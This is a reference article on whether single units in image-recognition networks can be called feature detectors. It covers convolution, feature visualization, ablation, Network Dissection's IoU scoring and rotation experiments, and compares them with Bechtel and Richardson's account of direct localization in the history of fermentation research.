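# Single-neuron feature detectors in vision networks and the assumption of direct localization

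## What it means to assign a function to a single unit

A feature detector is a part of a visual system, living or artificial, that responds to one kind of thing in an image and to little else. Between 2012 and 2021, researchers who studied image-recognition networks reported many feature detectors. These were single units that responded to lamps, curves, the border between a finely textured area and a smooth one, or Spider-Man. Each report assigned a function to a component, much as nineteenth-century physiologists assigned vision to the back of the brain. Philosophers of science use the term "direct localization" for assigning a whole function to a single component. Biologists have often started with direct localization and have often had to give up the result. To judge the reports, a reader needs to know what a unit is, what the usual experiments on it measure, and how much someone claims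 by calling it a "lamp detector".

### From image to activation maps

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, with three for each pixel giving the amounts of red, green and blue. A convolutional neural network takes in this grid and outputs a score for each category it has learned, such as "beagle" or "table lamp". The layers in between apply filters, which are small blocks of numbers called weights.

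A filter in the first layer might be three pixels wide and three high, with one weight per colour at each place, which makes 27 weights. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight on top of it, and adds up the products together with a constant, the bias. Most networks then turn any negative total into zero. The result at position (x, y) is

a(x, y) = max(0, b + Σ w(i, j, c) · p(x + i, y + j, c))

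where p stands for the pixel values, w for the weights and b for the bias, and the sum runs over the filter's columns, rows and colours. Take a filter for grey images with +1 down its left column, 0 down the middle, −1 down the right, and no bias. On a patch that is bright (1) on the left and dark (0) on the right, the total is 3. On an evenly lit patch the positive and negative terms cancel. On a patch with the dark side on the left the total is −3, which becomes 0. This filter responds to vertical edges, and only to those with the bright side on the left.

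The network applies the same filter at every position, and the results form a grid called the activation map, which shows where in the image the filter's pattern occurs and how strongly. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 maps. The next layer takes those maps as input, as the first layer took the three colours, so each of its three-by-three filters has 576 weights and can respond to combinations of what the earlier filters responded to. A filter in the second layer depends on a patch of the image five pixels across, and one in the third layer on a patch of seven. Because networks also shrink the maps along the way, units in late layers can depend on most of the image.

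Training starts with random weights, runs the network on labelled photographs, often more than a million, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Because nobody chooses the weights, researchers have to find out afterwards what function a filter has, if any.

A unit, or neuron, is one channel of a convolutional layer, made up of a filter and the map it produces. In the layers without filters that some networks also have, a unit is a single element. A unit "fires" when its activation is high somewhere in the map. Because the same filter is applied at every position, a unit that responds to lamps does so wherever they appear in the image.

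### How researchers study a unit

The easiest method is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most. If these dataset examples all show lamps, "lamp" is a natural label. However, they come from the top of the unit's activation range, so they do not show what activates it at half strength. They also cannot show whether the unit responds to lamps or to things that often appear with lamps in photographs, such as bedside tables.

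Feature visualization addresses the second problem. The researcher starts from random noise, calculates how each pixel would have to change for the unit to fire more strongly, changes all the pixels a little in that direction, and repeats this many times. The resulting image is made to excite the unit, so a bedside table appears in it only if the table contributes to the unit's firing. Without constraints, the procedure tends to produce images that look like television static, so researchers add constraints that favour smoother images, and their choice of constraints affects what they see.

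A tuning curve describes a unit's response more exactly, but covers only one property of the stimulus. The researcher varies that property, such as the orientation of a line, in small steps and plots the response. The curve shows how sharply the unit distinguishes nearby values, but the researcher must already suspect which property matters.

These methods all test what makes a unit fire, while ablation tests how its firing affects the network's performance. The researcher sets the unit's output to zero or another constant and measures how much performance drops. The network might lose a few points of accuracy on one category, or none at all.

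The practice of studying cells singly came from neuroscience, where physiologists had long recorded from one neuron at a time. Its best-known defence is the physiologist Horace Barlow's *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), which sets out five "dogmas" on how the firing of single neurons relates to perception. According to one, the sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as it can with as few active neurons as possible. Another ties perception to a small selection of high-level neurons, each standing for something about as complex as the meaning of a word. On that view, it makes sense to ask what a single cell stands for. Yet the doctrine is less atomistic than its reputation, because its first dogma gives the organized interactions between cells as the reason to study the nervous system at the cellular level, and the two dogmas above involve a small number of neurons rather than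 one.

### Decomposition and localization

*Discovering Complexity* (1993, reissued in 2010), by the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson, gives the fullest account of how researchers assign functions to parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, scattered work on mechanisms began to form a single perspective with this book. The book's opening chapter, *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery*, starts from the limits of human problem-solving. A chess game of 60 moves, with about 30 legal choices at each, can run in roughly 10^88 ways, too many for any player to search. Players instead use heuristics, rules of thumb that shorten the search by assuming something about the solution. Scientists studying a complex system also use heuristics, which fail systematically where their assumptions are false.

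The heuristic of decomposition assumes that an activity of a whole system results from a few simpler functions that interact little. A second heuristic, localization, then identifies each of those functions with a component. Bechtel and Richardson allow a component to be spread out in space, so it need not be one connected piece.

Both assume that the system is at least nearly decomposable, a notion from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. A system is nearly decomposable when the properties of its parts depend more on causal interactions within each subsystem than on interactions between subsystems. In the short run each subsystem then behaves almost independently of the rest, and in the long run it depends on them only in an aggregate way. An example that Bechtel and Richardson take from the geneticist Richard Lewontin shows how much this assumption simplifies a problem. Predicting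 the genetic make-up of a population with six genes, each in five variants, requires 24 variables if the genes pass to offspring independently and 15,624 if they are linked. Similarly, a network layer of 512 units requires 512 descriptions if the units can be understood singly, and another 130,816 if every pair matters.

Research that starts from these heuristics can reach one of three results. In direct localization, which the book also calls simple localization, researchers assign the whole function to one component, as biologists did when they held the cell nucleus responsible for genetic control. Bechtel and Richardson say that this assumption often guides the first models of a system "even if it seldom survives". In complex localization, researchers divide the function into subfunctions, assign each to a different component, and assume that the components interact linearly. The third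 result is an integrated system, whose parts depend on one another so heavily, through feedback or mutual correction, that the organization of the whole helps determine what each part does, and researchers cannot assign the subfunctions one by one.

### Fermentation: from zymase to an integrated system

The book follows one problem through all three. Yeast turns sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide, and for much of the nineteenth century chemists and biologists disputed whether this required a living cell. Louis Pasteur held that it did.

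In 1897 the chemist Eduard Buchner reported in *Alcoholic Fermentation Without Yeast Cells* that juice pressed from yeast could ferment sugar without any cells. He ground a kilogram of brewer's yeast with quartz sand and a powdery mineral earth, pressed the paste at 400 to 500 atmospheres, and obtained about half a litre of clear yellow juice. When he mixed the juice with cane sugar, it began to give off carbon dioxide within an hour and continued for days. The juice still fermented sugar after he passed it through a filter fine enough to hold back every cell. He concluded that the fermenting agent was a dissolved substance, "undoubtedly a protein", and named it zymase.

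This is direct localization, because it assigns one process to one enzyme. The experiment showed that the juice was sufficient for fermentation, but not that a single enzyme was responsible. More than a tenth of the juice was dry matter, a mixture of whatever the cells had contained, and when Buchner tried to precipitate the active substance with alcohol, the activity disappeared. He also observed that known enzymes only split substances with water, a far simpler process than the breakdown of sugar. By 1905 he and a colleague had divided zymase into two enzymes.

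The next stage was to explain fermentation as a chain of reactions. *Mechanistic Ideas of Life* (2011), a set of Bechtel's lecture slides, lays out the reasoning. One molecule of sugar has six carbon atoms and yields two molecules of alcohol and two of carbon dioxide. This clearly takes more than one step, so chemists looked for intermediate compounds. A real intermediate had to occur in fermenting cells, and yeast had to break it down as fast as sugar. Pyruvic acid met both conditions. In 1913 Carl Neuberg proposed a sequence in which sugar becomes methylglyoxal, methylglyoxal becomes pyruvic acid, and pyruvic acid splits into carbon dioxide and an aldehyde. The aldehyde then reacts with more methylglyoxal to give alcohol and more pyruvic acid. Bechtel and Richardson count this as a linear model, although the pyruvic acid from the last step returns to an earlier one.

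Neuberg's chain had two faults. It included methylglyoxal, which does not appear in fermentation, and it gave phosphates no role, although Arthur Harden and William Young had discovered that the juice stopped working unless the experimenter added them. The second edition of Harden's *Alcoholic Fermentation* (1914) already had chapters on phosphates and on a "co-enzyme" next to the one on zymase.

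Around 1930 biochemists discovered ATP, a phosphate compound that carries energy within cells, and began to understand the role of phosphates in fermentation. Brewers use fermentation to make alcohol, but yeast uses it to get energy, which it stores in the phosphate bonds of ATP. The pathway biochemists worked out in the 1930s uses some ATP in its early steps and regains more in later ones, so the early steps cannot continue without the later ones. Bechtel (1986), in *Building interlevel pathways*, argues that this organization governs the chemical events and therefore belongs in any explanation of them.

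Later work on phosphofructokinase, one enzyme of the pathway, shows what integration means in practice. In *Mechanism and Biological Explanation*, Bechtel (2011) describes how the enzyme's own products stimulate it, while ATP, one of the substances it works on, inhibits it. Later steps in the pathway produce ATP in larger quantities, so how fast the enzyme works depends on what has happened downstream. In yeast extract, the concentration of one of the pathway's products rises and falls about once a minute, which no one would expect from a list that gave each enzyme one job.

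### Why a false localization can still be useful

On this account, zymase was a mistake, because no single enzyme ferments sugar. Bechtel and Richardson still consider such mistakes a sensible way to begin, mainly because simple hypotheses fail in informative ways. In *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, the philosopher Petri Ylikoski explains that a complex hypothesis can go wrong in so many places that its failure reveals little about where the error is, whereas a simple one gives the researcher a definite question to ask. Success can be even less instructive, because a correct direct localization identifies the part that produces the effect but leaves the researcher to explain how that part does it, which is the original problem on a smaller scale.

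A second reason is historical. Bechtel claims that scientists have recognized feedback and cycles only after they had a step-by-step account and could notice departures from it. Research on fermentation supports this. Scientists discovered that fermentation needs phosphates by studying cell-free juice, the same preparation that had suggested a single enzyme was responsible.

Silberstein and Chemero dispute this scheme in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*. They argue that neuroscience already contains explanations in which decomposition and localization both fail, so localizing is not the only way to explain a biological system. The thesis *Decomposing complexity* argues that near-decomposability is the wrong kind of modularity to look for in biochemical pathways. Bechtel and Richardson themselves concede that a research programme's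 results may be artifacts of its simplifying assumptions. Researchers can learn from a false localization only if they run an experiment that could disprove it.

### Five tests for a detector

For units in vision networks, it helps to spell out what such experiments would have to check. The five tests below are this reference's own device, not a standard from the literature. For a unit that someone calls a detector of X:

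- **Selectivity:** when the unit fires, X is present.
- **Coverage:** when X is present, the unit fires.
- **Purity:** the unit has no second function.
- **Use:** later layers use the unit as a sign of X.
- **Exclusivity:** no other unit carries X.

Suppose a "lamp unit" is tested on 10,000 photographs of rooms, 500 of which contain a lamp. The unit fires strongly on 200 photographs, and 190 of those show lamps. Most people would call it selective, since 95 per cent of the photographs it fires on show lamps. But those 190 are only 38 per cent of the photographs that contain a lamp. Inspection shows that the unit responds to glowing fabric shades and misses bare bulbs and metal desk lamps.

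Adding photographs from an aquarium shows that the unit fires just as strongly for jellyfish, which are also pale, glowing and dome-shaped. The next layer has weights that carry the unit's output towards the "jellyfish" score, so the unit fails on purity. Its high selectivity depended partly on the choice of photographs, because a collection without jellyfish could never have revealed the second function.

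Next the researcher ablates the unit, and accuracy on lamp photographs falls from 80 to 71 per cent. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the network uses the unit to recognize lamps, because removing a unit can also upset later layers that rely on its usual level of output. Bechtel and Richardson repeat the psychologist Richard Gregory's warning that a radio may hum when someone removes a resistor, but this does not make the resistor a hum-suppressor. The evidence is stronger if artificially raising the unit's activation also raises the "lamp" score, and if the researcher can trace the weights that connect the two.

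The last test is exclusivity. Accuracy is still 71 per cent after the researcher ablates the lamp unit, so something else in the network carries information about lamps, and a search finds five other units that respond to them. The lamp unit therefore fails this test. The other units also make the ablation result harder to interpret. If they had fully compensated for the loss, accuracy would have stayed at 80 per cent, and the researcher might have wrongly concluded that the network did not use the lamp unit at all.

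Full direct localization requires all five tests because it assigns the whole function to one unit and no other function to that unit. Complex localization is less demanding. If one unit handles fabric shades and another bare bulbs, each should be expected to cover "lamp" poorly. Ylikoski also notes that complex localization does not require a component to serve only one function. When purity and exclusivity fail together, the failures are harder to explain by dividing the function among several units. Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions, would produce both failures.

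An integrated system would also look different here than it does in yeast. In an ordinary convolutional network, activity passes only forward, from the image to the scores, so no later layer can change how the lamp unit responds to a given image. The unit's function could still depend on other units, because training adjusts all the weights together and a later layer may respond to the lamp unit's output only in combination with theirs. High activation might then mean "lamp" when one group of units is active and "jellyfish" when another is, and a researcher who recorded from the lamp unit alone could not tell which.

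## Object-detecting units and Network Dissection, 2012 to 2017

Early reports of detectors came from two kinds of search. Some researchers started with a concept, such as "face", and looked for a unit in a network that responded to it. Others started with the units and asked people what each one responded to. Both searches found striking units, but critics soon doubted that single units were the right thing to study. In 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) introduced Network Dissection, which scored every unit in a network against more than a thousand concepts, and used it to test that doubt.

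### A neuron for faces

Neuroscientists had conjectured that the brain contains "grandmother cells", neurons that respond only to something very specific, such as the face of one's grandmother. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) asked in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* whether a network could develop such a neuron for faces without labels showing which images contained them.

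The researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, on single frames from 10 million YouTube videos. Training also penalized activity, which encouraged the network to represent each image with few active units. The network had nine layers and a billion weights, and training took three days on 1,000 machines. Unlike in a convolutional network, each unit had its own weights for its own patch of the image, so "unit" here means a single element rather than a channel.

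The team presented the results at a conference in 2012. Their test set contained 37,000 images, of which 13,026 showed faces and the rest random objects. They tried 20 thresholds for each neuron and counted an image as a face if the neuron's activation exceeded the threshold. The best neuron, at its best threshold, classified 81.7 per cent of the images correctly. Answering "not a face" every time would have scored 64.8 per cent. Before training, the network's best neuron scored 67 per cent. The best of 100,000 simple filters cut from the training images scored 74 per cent. On similar test sets, the network's best neuron scored 74.8 per cent for cat faces and 76.7 per cent for human bodies, compared with about 68 per cent for the best simple filters.

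Because the researchers picked the best of many neurons using the test images, some of that neuron's lead over guessing could be luck. But they picked the untrained neuron and the simple filter the same way, and both did worse. More convincing evidence comes from a control experiment in which the team removed every training image where a standard program found a face, then retrained the network. The best neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5 per cent, slightly below that of the best simple filter, so its accuracy did depend on faces in the training images.

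The neuron's accuracy of 81.7 per cent leaves unclear how well it detected faces, because that figure does not separate missed faces from false alarms. If all of the roughly 6,800 errors were missed faces, the neuron responded to only 48 per cent of the faces; if all were false alarms, a third of the images it responded to showed no face. With an even split, it would have responded to 74 per cent of the faces, and 74 per cent of the images it responded to would have shown one. The team took the 48 test images that activated the neuron most, and an image synthesized to excite it, as confirmation that it had learned the concept of a face. Its response held up when they enlarged, shifted or turned a few test faces.

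None of these experiments tested whether the network used the neuron. The researchers reused the whole network as a starting point for sorting photographs into about 22,000 categories, which raised accuracy from 13.6 to 15.8 per cent. But that gain came from all the learned weights together, and the face neuron's share is unknown.

### Objects inside a network trained on scenes

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, started with individual units and compared them in two versions of AlexNet, an influential 2012 network with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) followed by three layers without filters. One version had learned to sort ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled photographs into 1,000 object categories. The other had learned to sort 2.4 million photographs from the Places collection into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom or art gallery.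 Its training labels did not identify objects within the scenes, such as beds or paintings.

The researchers first tested whether the scene network relied on objects. They took correctly classified photographs in which people had outlined every object, and repeatedly removed the object or region whose loss lowered the score for the correct scene least. They stopped when the network got the scene wrong. The remaining image contained roughly the minimum the network needed to recognize the scene. It included the bed in 87 per cent of bedrooms, the paintings in 81 per cent of art galleries, and the bookcases in 96 per cent of bookstores.

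To find the part of an image that excited a single unit, they then covered the image with a small patch, 11 pixels square, at about 5,000 different positions and recorded how far the unit's activation dropped each time. Units in the last convolutional layer depended on a region about 72 pixels across, small enough to hold one object, although they could in principle have depended on a region 195 pixels across.

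For each unit, the team showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk the 60 images that activated it most, each cropped to the region the unit responded to. The workers named the common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and said whether the theme was a colour, a texture, a part, an object or something else. A unit's "precision" was the share of its images that fit the theme. About 60 per cent of the units in each layer had a precision above 75 per cent, and the team analysed the themes of those units.

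The last convolutional layer of the scene network had 256 units, of which 15 detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps. Each lamp unit responded to a particular type of lamp, and the units for people responded to figures of different sizes or to people doing different things. Another 115 units did not detect objects. The object network had fewer object units, and 15 of them detected dogs, which fits a training set with many animal categories.

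The number of units that detected an object correlated only moderately (0.54) with how often the object appeared in photographs of scenes, but strongly (0.84) with the number of scene categories for which it was the most informative object. Training seems to have given more units to the objects that helped most in classifying scenes.

This is closer to complex localization than to direct localization. Zhou and colleagues described objects as a "distributed code" for scenes, meaning that many kinds of scene share the same objects and no single unit stands for a bedroom. On their account, the network divides scene recognition into smaller jobs, such as finding beds and finding lamps. Several units often do the same job, so the six lamp units fail the exclusivity test even according to the original report.

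The 60-image procedure also gives little information about how much of a category a unit responds to. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, repeated a version of it on AlexNet with 721,536 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, or about 720 per category. Even if a unit's top 60 images all come from one category, they make up only a twelfth of that category, and the unit might not respond to the rest. When Gale and colleagues measured responses to all the photographs, the most selective units missed many members of their category, responded to many non-members, or both. Their standard is strict, because ImageNet has separate categories for many dog breeds, and a unit that responds to dogs in general would produce false alarms for every breed. Still, precision measured on 60 images should not be treated as a measure of a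 detector's reliability. Zhou and colleagues also had some better evidence. They compared units against object outlines in a separate set of photographs and reported that many units matched them well.

### Random directions and dedicated units

By the time the scene-network paper appeared, two groups had already questioned the practice of interpreting units one by one. The activations of a layer with n units can be pictured as a point in an n-dimensional space, with one axis for each unit. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) pointed out that inspecting units singly assumes these axes are more informative than other directions in the space.

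A direction is a weighted sum of units. Suppose a layer has three units with activations 2, 0 and 5 on some image. The direction with weights 0.6, −0.5 and 0.6 then has the value 0.6 × 2 − 0.5 × 0 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2. Researchers can rank images by this value, just as they can by a single unit's activation, and look at the highest-ranked ones.

Szegedy and colleagues collected the images that most strongly activated single units and random directions, which are mixtures of units with random weights. They did this in AlexNet and in a small network that reads handwritten digits. In the digit network, the top images for a single unit shared a visual property, such as a round stroke at the bottom. The top images for a random direction also shared one, such as a loop at the lower left. The AlexNet results looked the same. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole and that single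 units are no better than random directions for finding it. If that were right, saying that a unit detects lamps would be as trivial as saying that a random mixture of units does, and it would be a mistake to localize a function in a single unit.

But the comparison was informal, because the researchers judged the images by eye and looked only at those that activated each unit or direction most. A good network places similar images close together in its activation space, so the images at the far end of almost any direction may well resemble one another. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that such an analysis does not explain how the network behaves on the rest of the images. They did not repeat the test on the network with the face neuron, though they used that network elsewhere in the paper.

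Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, raised a different objection. They accepted that single units were reasonable to study and asked how many object classes have a unit of their own. Under their strict definition, a grandmother cell for cats should respond strongly to all cats and to nothing else. They recognized that the images that activate a unit most strongly cannot establish this on their own.

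They used conv5 of an ImageNet-trained AlexNet and photographs of objects from 20 classes, each cropped to a hand-drawn box. For each unit and class, they ranked the objects by activation and calculated average precision, which is high only if most members of the class rank above the other objects. They found units that came close to the definition for only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats. For most classes, precision fell steeply when a unit had to cover even a modest share of the examples.

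The next experiment measured how many units each class needs. The researchers trained a simple classifier on all 256 units, ranked the units by the size of their weights for a given class, and trained new classifiers on only the top one, two, three and so on. For people, one unit was enough to reach half the performance of the full set. Cats, dogs and television sets needed two, and sofas needed 25. Reaching 90 per cent of full performance took 15 units for people, 20 for cats, and 100 for cows or sofas. Even detecting people, the class with the best single unit, therefore depended on information from other units.

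Agrawal and colleagues called this a distributed code. They also found that the 50 most useful units for one class overlapped little with the 50 for another, unless the classes were related, and they read this as more evidence of distribution. The small overlap fits complex localization at least as well, because if cats and sofas each rely on a largely separate group of units, each function is located in a group.

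### How Network Dissection scores a unit

Earlier evidence came mostly from people judging the few images that activated a unit most strongly. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced this with a calculation over a large collection of labelled images. It treats each unit as if it had been built to mark every pixel belonging to one concept, such as a lamp, and measures how well the unit does this.

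The grading requires images in which the concepts are already marked, so the team merged five existing collections into one called Broden, for "broadly and densely labelled". It contains 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts, which are objects, object parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Labels for scenes and textures apply to a whole image, and the others apply to single pixels. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel on the front leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Broden has far more examples of some concepts than of others, with an average of about 59,000 images per colour and 38 per scene.

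The procedure first runs every Broden image through the network, whose weights stay fixed, and collects the unit's activation map for each image. It then sets a threshold T for each unit k, equal to the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions in all images. Units that usually activate weakly get lower thresholds than those that activate strongly, so every unit marks about the same total area.

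The activation maps are much coarser than the images. In AlexNet's conv5, a map has 13 by 13 positions, so each position corresponds to a block of the image roughly 17 pixels wide. The method enlarges the map to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which smoothly fills in the values between neighbouring positions. It then marks every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. The marked area in image x is the unit's mask, M(k, x).

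Finally the method compares this mask with the area L(c, x) that people labelled as concept c, using intersection over union:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M(k, x) ∩ L(c, x)| / Σ |M(k, x) ∪ L(c, x)|

The numerator counts the pixels in both areas, and the denominator counts those in at least one. Both counts include only images that have some label of the same type as c, because a photograph without material labels cannot help determine whether a unit detects wood. A perfect match scores 1 and no overlap scores 0.

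Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept exceeded 0.04. If a unit passed this threshold for several concepts, they kept only the one with the highest IoU. For each layer, they counted the concepts with at least one detector and called this the number of "unique detectors", so ten "car" detectors add only one to the count.

### What a score of 0.04 requires

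A unit could pass as a "lamp detector" with an IoU of 0.04 even if about four-fifths of the area it marks lies outside any lamp. In a simplified example with a million pixels, the unit marks 0.5 per cent of them (5,000) and lamps cover 2 per cent (20,000). For an IoU of 0.04, the two areas must share about 962 pixels, because the union then contains 5,000 + 20,000 − 962 = 24,038 pixels and 962 / 24,038 is about 0.04. About 19 per cent of the pixels that the unit marks therefore belong to lamps (its precision), and it marks about 5 per cent of the lamp pixels (its recall).

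The highest possible IoU in this example is only 0.25, which the unit would reach if all 5,000 marked pixels lay inside the concept, making the union 20,000 pixels. For a concept that covered more than 12.5 per cent of the pixels, no unit could reach 0.04, however well it followed the concept. Low scores are therefore partly due to the threshold, which makes every unit mark a small area whatever it responds to.

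An IoU of 0.04 is well above chance. If the 5,000 marked pixels fell at random, about 100 of them would land on the concept, for an IoU of 0.004. A unit at the cut-off overlaps its concept nearly ten times as much. This is good evidence that the unit is connected to the concept, but weak evidence that it detects the concept reliably.

The three quantities are related by a simple formula:

1 / IoU = 1 / precision + 1 / recall − 1

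Neither precision nor recall can therefore be lower than the IoU. Bau and colleagues published an example of a train unit in ResNet-152, a much deeper network than AlexNet, with an IoU of 0.293. At least 29 per cent of the area it marks is train, and it marks at least 29 per cent of all train pixels. A unit in another network, VGG-16, also counts as a train detector, but its IoU of 0.058 guarantees only about 6 per cent on each measure.

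Pixel recall also differs from coverage, which is how often a unit fires when its object is present. A unit that marked only the front of every locomotive would have low pixel recall but would fire whenever a train was present. Gale and colleagues retested some of the units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that Network Dissection had labelled as object detectors, this time checking whether they fired on the right images, and again found poor hit rates and high false-alarm rates.

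Bau and colleagues defended the cut-off by noting that moving it changes how many units count as detectors but not how networks rank. This is a good reason to trust comparisons between networks or layers, which were their main purpose, but it doesn't show whether a particular unit deserves its label.

### What people made of the labels, and which networks have detectors

The team also asked raters to check the labels. Raters saw 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of them. The phrases came either from Network Dissection or from people who had looked at the unit earlier. At conv5 of the scene-trained AlexNet, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of the human ones. At conv1 the figures were 37 and 82 per cent, largely because Broden had too few names for simple colours and textures.

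These percentages cover only units that people had already found interpretable, which at conv5 meant 194 of 256. Raters therefore accepted the labels of about 138 units, just over half the layer. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the study, broke the conv5 result down by type of concept. Raters accepted 86 per cent of scene labels and 75 per cent of object labels, but only 39 per cent of texture labels. The method labelled one unit "crosswalk" that people had described as responding to horizontal lines, and another "chequered" that they had described as responding to windows. In each case both descriptions fit the top images, and the label depends on which words the collection contains. Later researchers developed other automatic labels and criticized the matching of units to concepts in more detail.

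A set of workshop slides by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, gives counts of the object detectors in the last convolutional layer of four networks:

| Network | Training images | Units that detect objects | Different objects | Units per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Places | 81 | 40 | 2.0 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 21 | 2.3 |
| ResNet | Places | 774 | 84 | 9.2 |
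| ResNet | ImageNet | 858 | 75 | 11.4 |

The last column follows from the two before it. ResNet has about ten times as many object units as AlexNet when both are trained on Places, and more than 17 times as many when both are trained on ImageNet. But it detects only two to four times as many different objects, so most of its extra units detect an object that another unit already detects.

The number of detectors also depends on what a network has to learn. Bau and colleagues applied the method to versions of AlexNet trained on tasks without human labels, such as reassembling a scrambled image or predicting a video's sound. These networks had many texture units and few object units. One network trained to colour grey photographs had almost no colour units, since it had never received colour as input.

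Units can also change function. When the researchers retrained an object network on scenes, a unit that had responded to white dogs came to respond to waterfalls. Of the 256 conv5 units, 139 kept their concept. All but eight of the other 117 moved to a concept that resembled the old one, usually in shape, texture or colour. This suggests that some labels were more specific than what the units had learned. The unit that switched from white dogs to waterfalls, for example, may have responded all along to something like a bright, ragged patch.

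The number of detectors can also change without a matching change in accuracy. The team tripled the width of conv5 from 256 to 768 units and simplified the layers after it. The new network had many more unique detectors but about the same accuracy. Adding batch normalization, a common training aid that rescales the activations in each layer, raised accuracy slightly, from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent, but considerably reduced the number of detectors. A network can evidently classify well without units that match human concepts.

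### Rotating a layer

With an automatic score, Bau and colleagues at MIT could revisit the claim that single units are no better than random directions. They considered two hypotheses. The first was that most directions in activation space match some concept, so it is unsurprising that single units do too. The second was that such directions are rare and training aligns the units with them.

To decide between the two hypotheses, Network Dissection rotated the space of activations. A rotation replaces the old axes with new ones at right angles to each other and preserves distances, so any two images remain as similar as before. In a layer with two units, one that fires only for lamps and one that fires only for cars, a lamp might give the activations (1, 0) and a car (0, 1). After a rotation by 45 degrees, the first new axis is 0.7 × lamp + 0.7 × car and the second is 0.7 × car − 0.7 × lamp.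 The first responds equally to both objects. The second still responds to cars, but lamps no longer have their own axis. Rotating the axes back recovers the original activations, so no information is lost.

The researchers applied a random rotation to the 256 units of conv5 in a scene-trained AlexNet, which made each new axis a weighted sum of all 256 units. They then scored the new axes with Network Dissection as if they were units, and the number of unique detectors fell by 80 per cent. They also applied the rotation in stages, from one-fifth of the way to the full rotation, and the number declined as the rotation increased.

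The rotation did not hurt classification, because the rest of the network computes exactly what it did before if it first reverses the rotation. In the extended study, Zhou and colleagues ran a tougher test. They erased the last three layers of an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene and retrained them from scratch, once on the normal output of the convolutional layers and once on a rotated version. Accuracy was 51.9 per cent with the normal output and 51.7 per cent with the rotated one. They also repeated the full rotation ten times each on a scene network and an object network, and the number of detectors dropped in both.

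This result is direct evidence against Szegedy and colleagues' view that units are no better than random directions. If they were right, replacing units with random directions would have left the count roughly unchanged. The extended study also suggests that the earlier comparison missed the difference because it relied on top images, which don't show how a unit or direction responds to the rest of the collection. For some concepts, such as heads, a random direction's top images looked highly consistent, but the direction scored worse than the best unit when the researchers measured both over the whole collection.

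Later work supports the conclusion that the axes are special. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compares networks that differ in their random starting weights, design or training images. It reports that units in one network correspond better to units in another than to randomly rotated axes, so separate networks tend to arrive at similar units. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026), de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues applied the same kind of test to 12 language models and found a small but consistent advantage for the real units. They also cite a 2026 study by Khosla and colleagues that found such an advantage in vision networks and in the brain's sensory areas.

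Random directions are a weak baseline, however. The language-model study also searched for the best rotation, and the real units fell well short of it. For vision networks, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) reports directions that combine a few units and are easier to interpret than the individual units. Units can therefore be much better than random mixtures without being the features the network uses.

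### A second function, other units and later layers

The rotation experiment compares numbers of labels, and each unit contributes at most one. A unit that responded to both lamps and jellyfish would count the same as one that responded only to lamps, provided that it scored above 0.04 for lamps. Random rotation would dilute the responses of either kind of unit and lower the count. The count could therefore drop by 80 per cent even if most units in the layer had two or more functions. De Varda and colleagues likewise argue that a unit in a language model can respond to several unrelated things and still be more informative than a random mixture.

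Some published examples suggested that units were not specific to their labels. One GoogLeNet unit, shown as a dog detector with an IoU of 0.152, also responded to horses. Another, shown as an aeroplane detector, also responded to white ellipsoids. Bau and colleagues said these units detect a more general concept than the label, which is plausible for dogs and horses. The choice of threshold can also hide other concepts that a unit responds to. Zhou and colleagues examined one unit that matched paintings and another that matched horses at the usual threshold of 0.5 per cent. When they loosened the threshold so that the units marked a larger area, "brown" became the best label for both.

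Weak activations of this kind may matter to a network. Agrawal and colleagues found that conv5 units in their AlexNet were active at about 28 per cent of positions, more than 50 times the share that Network Dissection examines. When they replaced every positive activation with 1, so that strong and weak responses counted equally, the average precision of a classifier using these activations fell only from 65.6 to 60.8. Much of the information a later layer could get from a unit is therefore in whether the unit is active at all, and a label based on its strongest responses may describe only a small part of that information.

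The method is even less suited to showing exclusivity. It scores each unit separately, and its count of unique detectors treats ten units for one concept as one. Zhou and colleagues listed as a limitation that it cannot identify a group of units that jointly represent a concept. Their finding that ResNet had, on average, nine or more units for each object it detected is evidence against exclusivity.

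Network Dissection records activations without changing them, so it doesn't test whether the network uses a given unit. The retraining result doesn't test this either, because it concerns what new layers can learn. Layers trained on rotated activations worked without a lamp unit because they could extract the lamp information from a mixture of activations. The original layers were trained with the lamp unit and may still depend on it.

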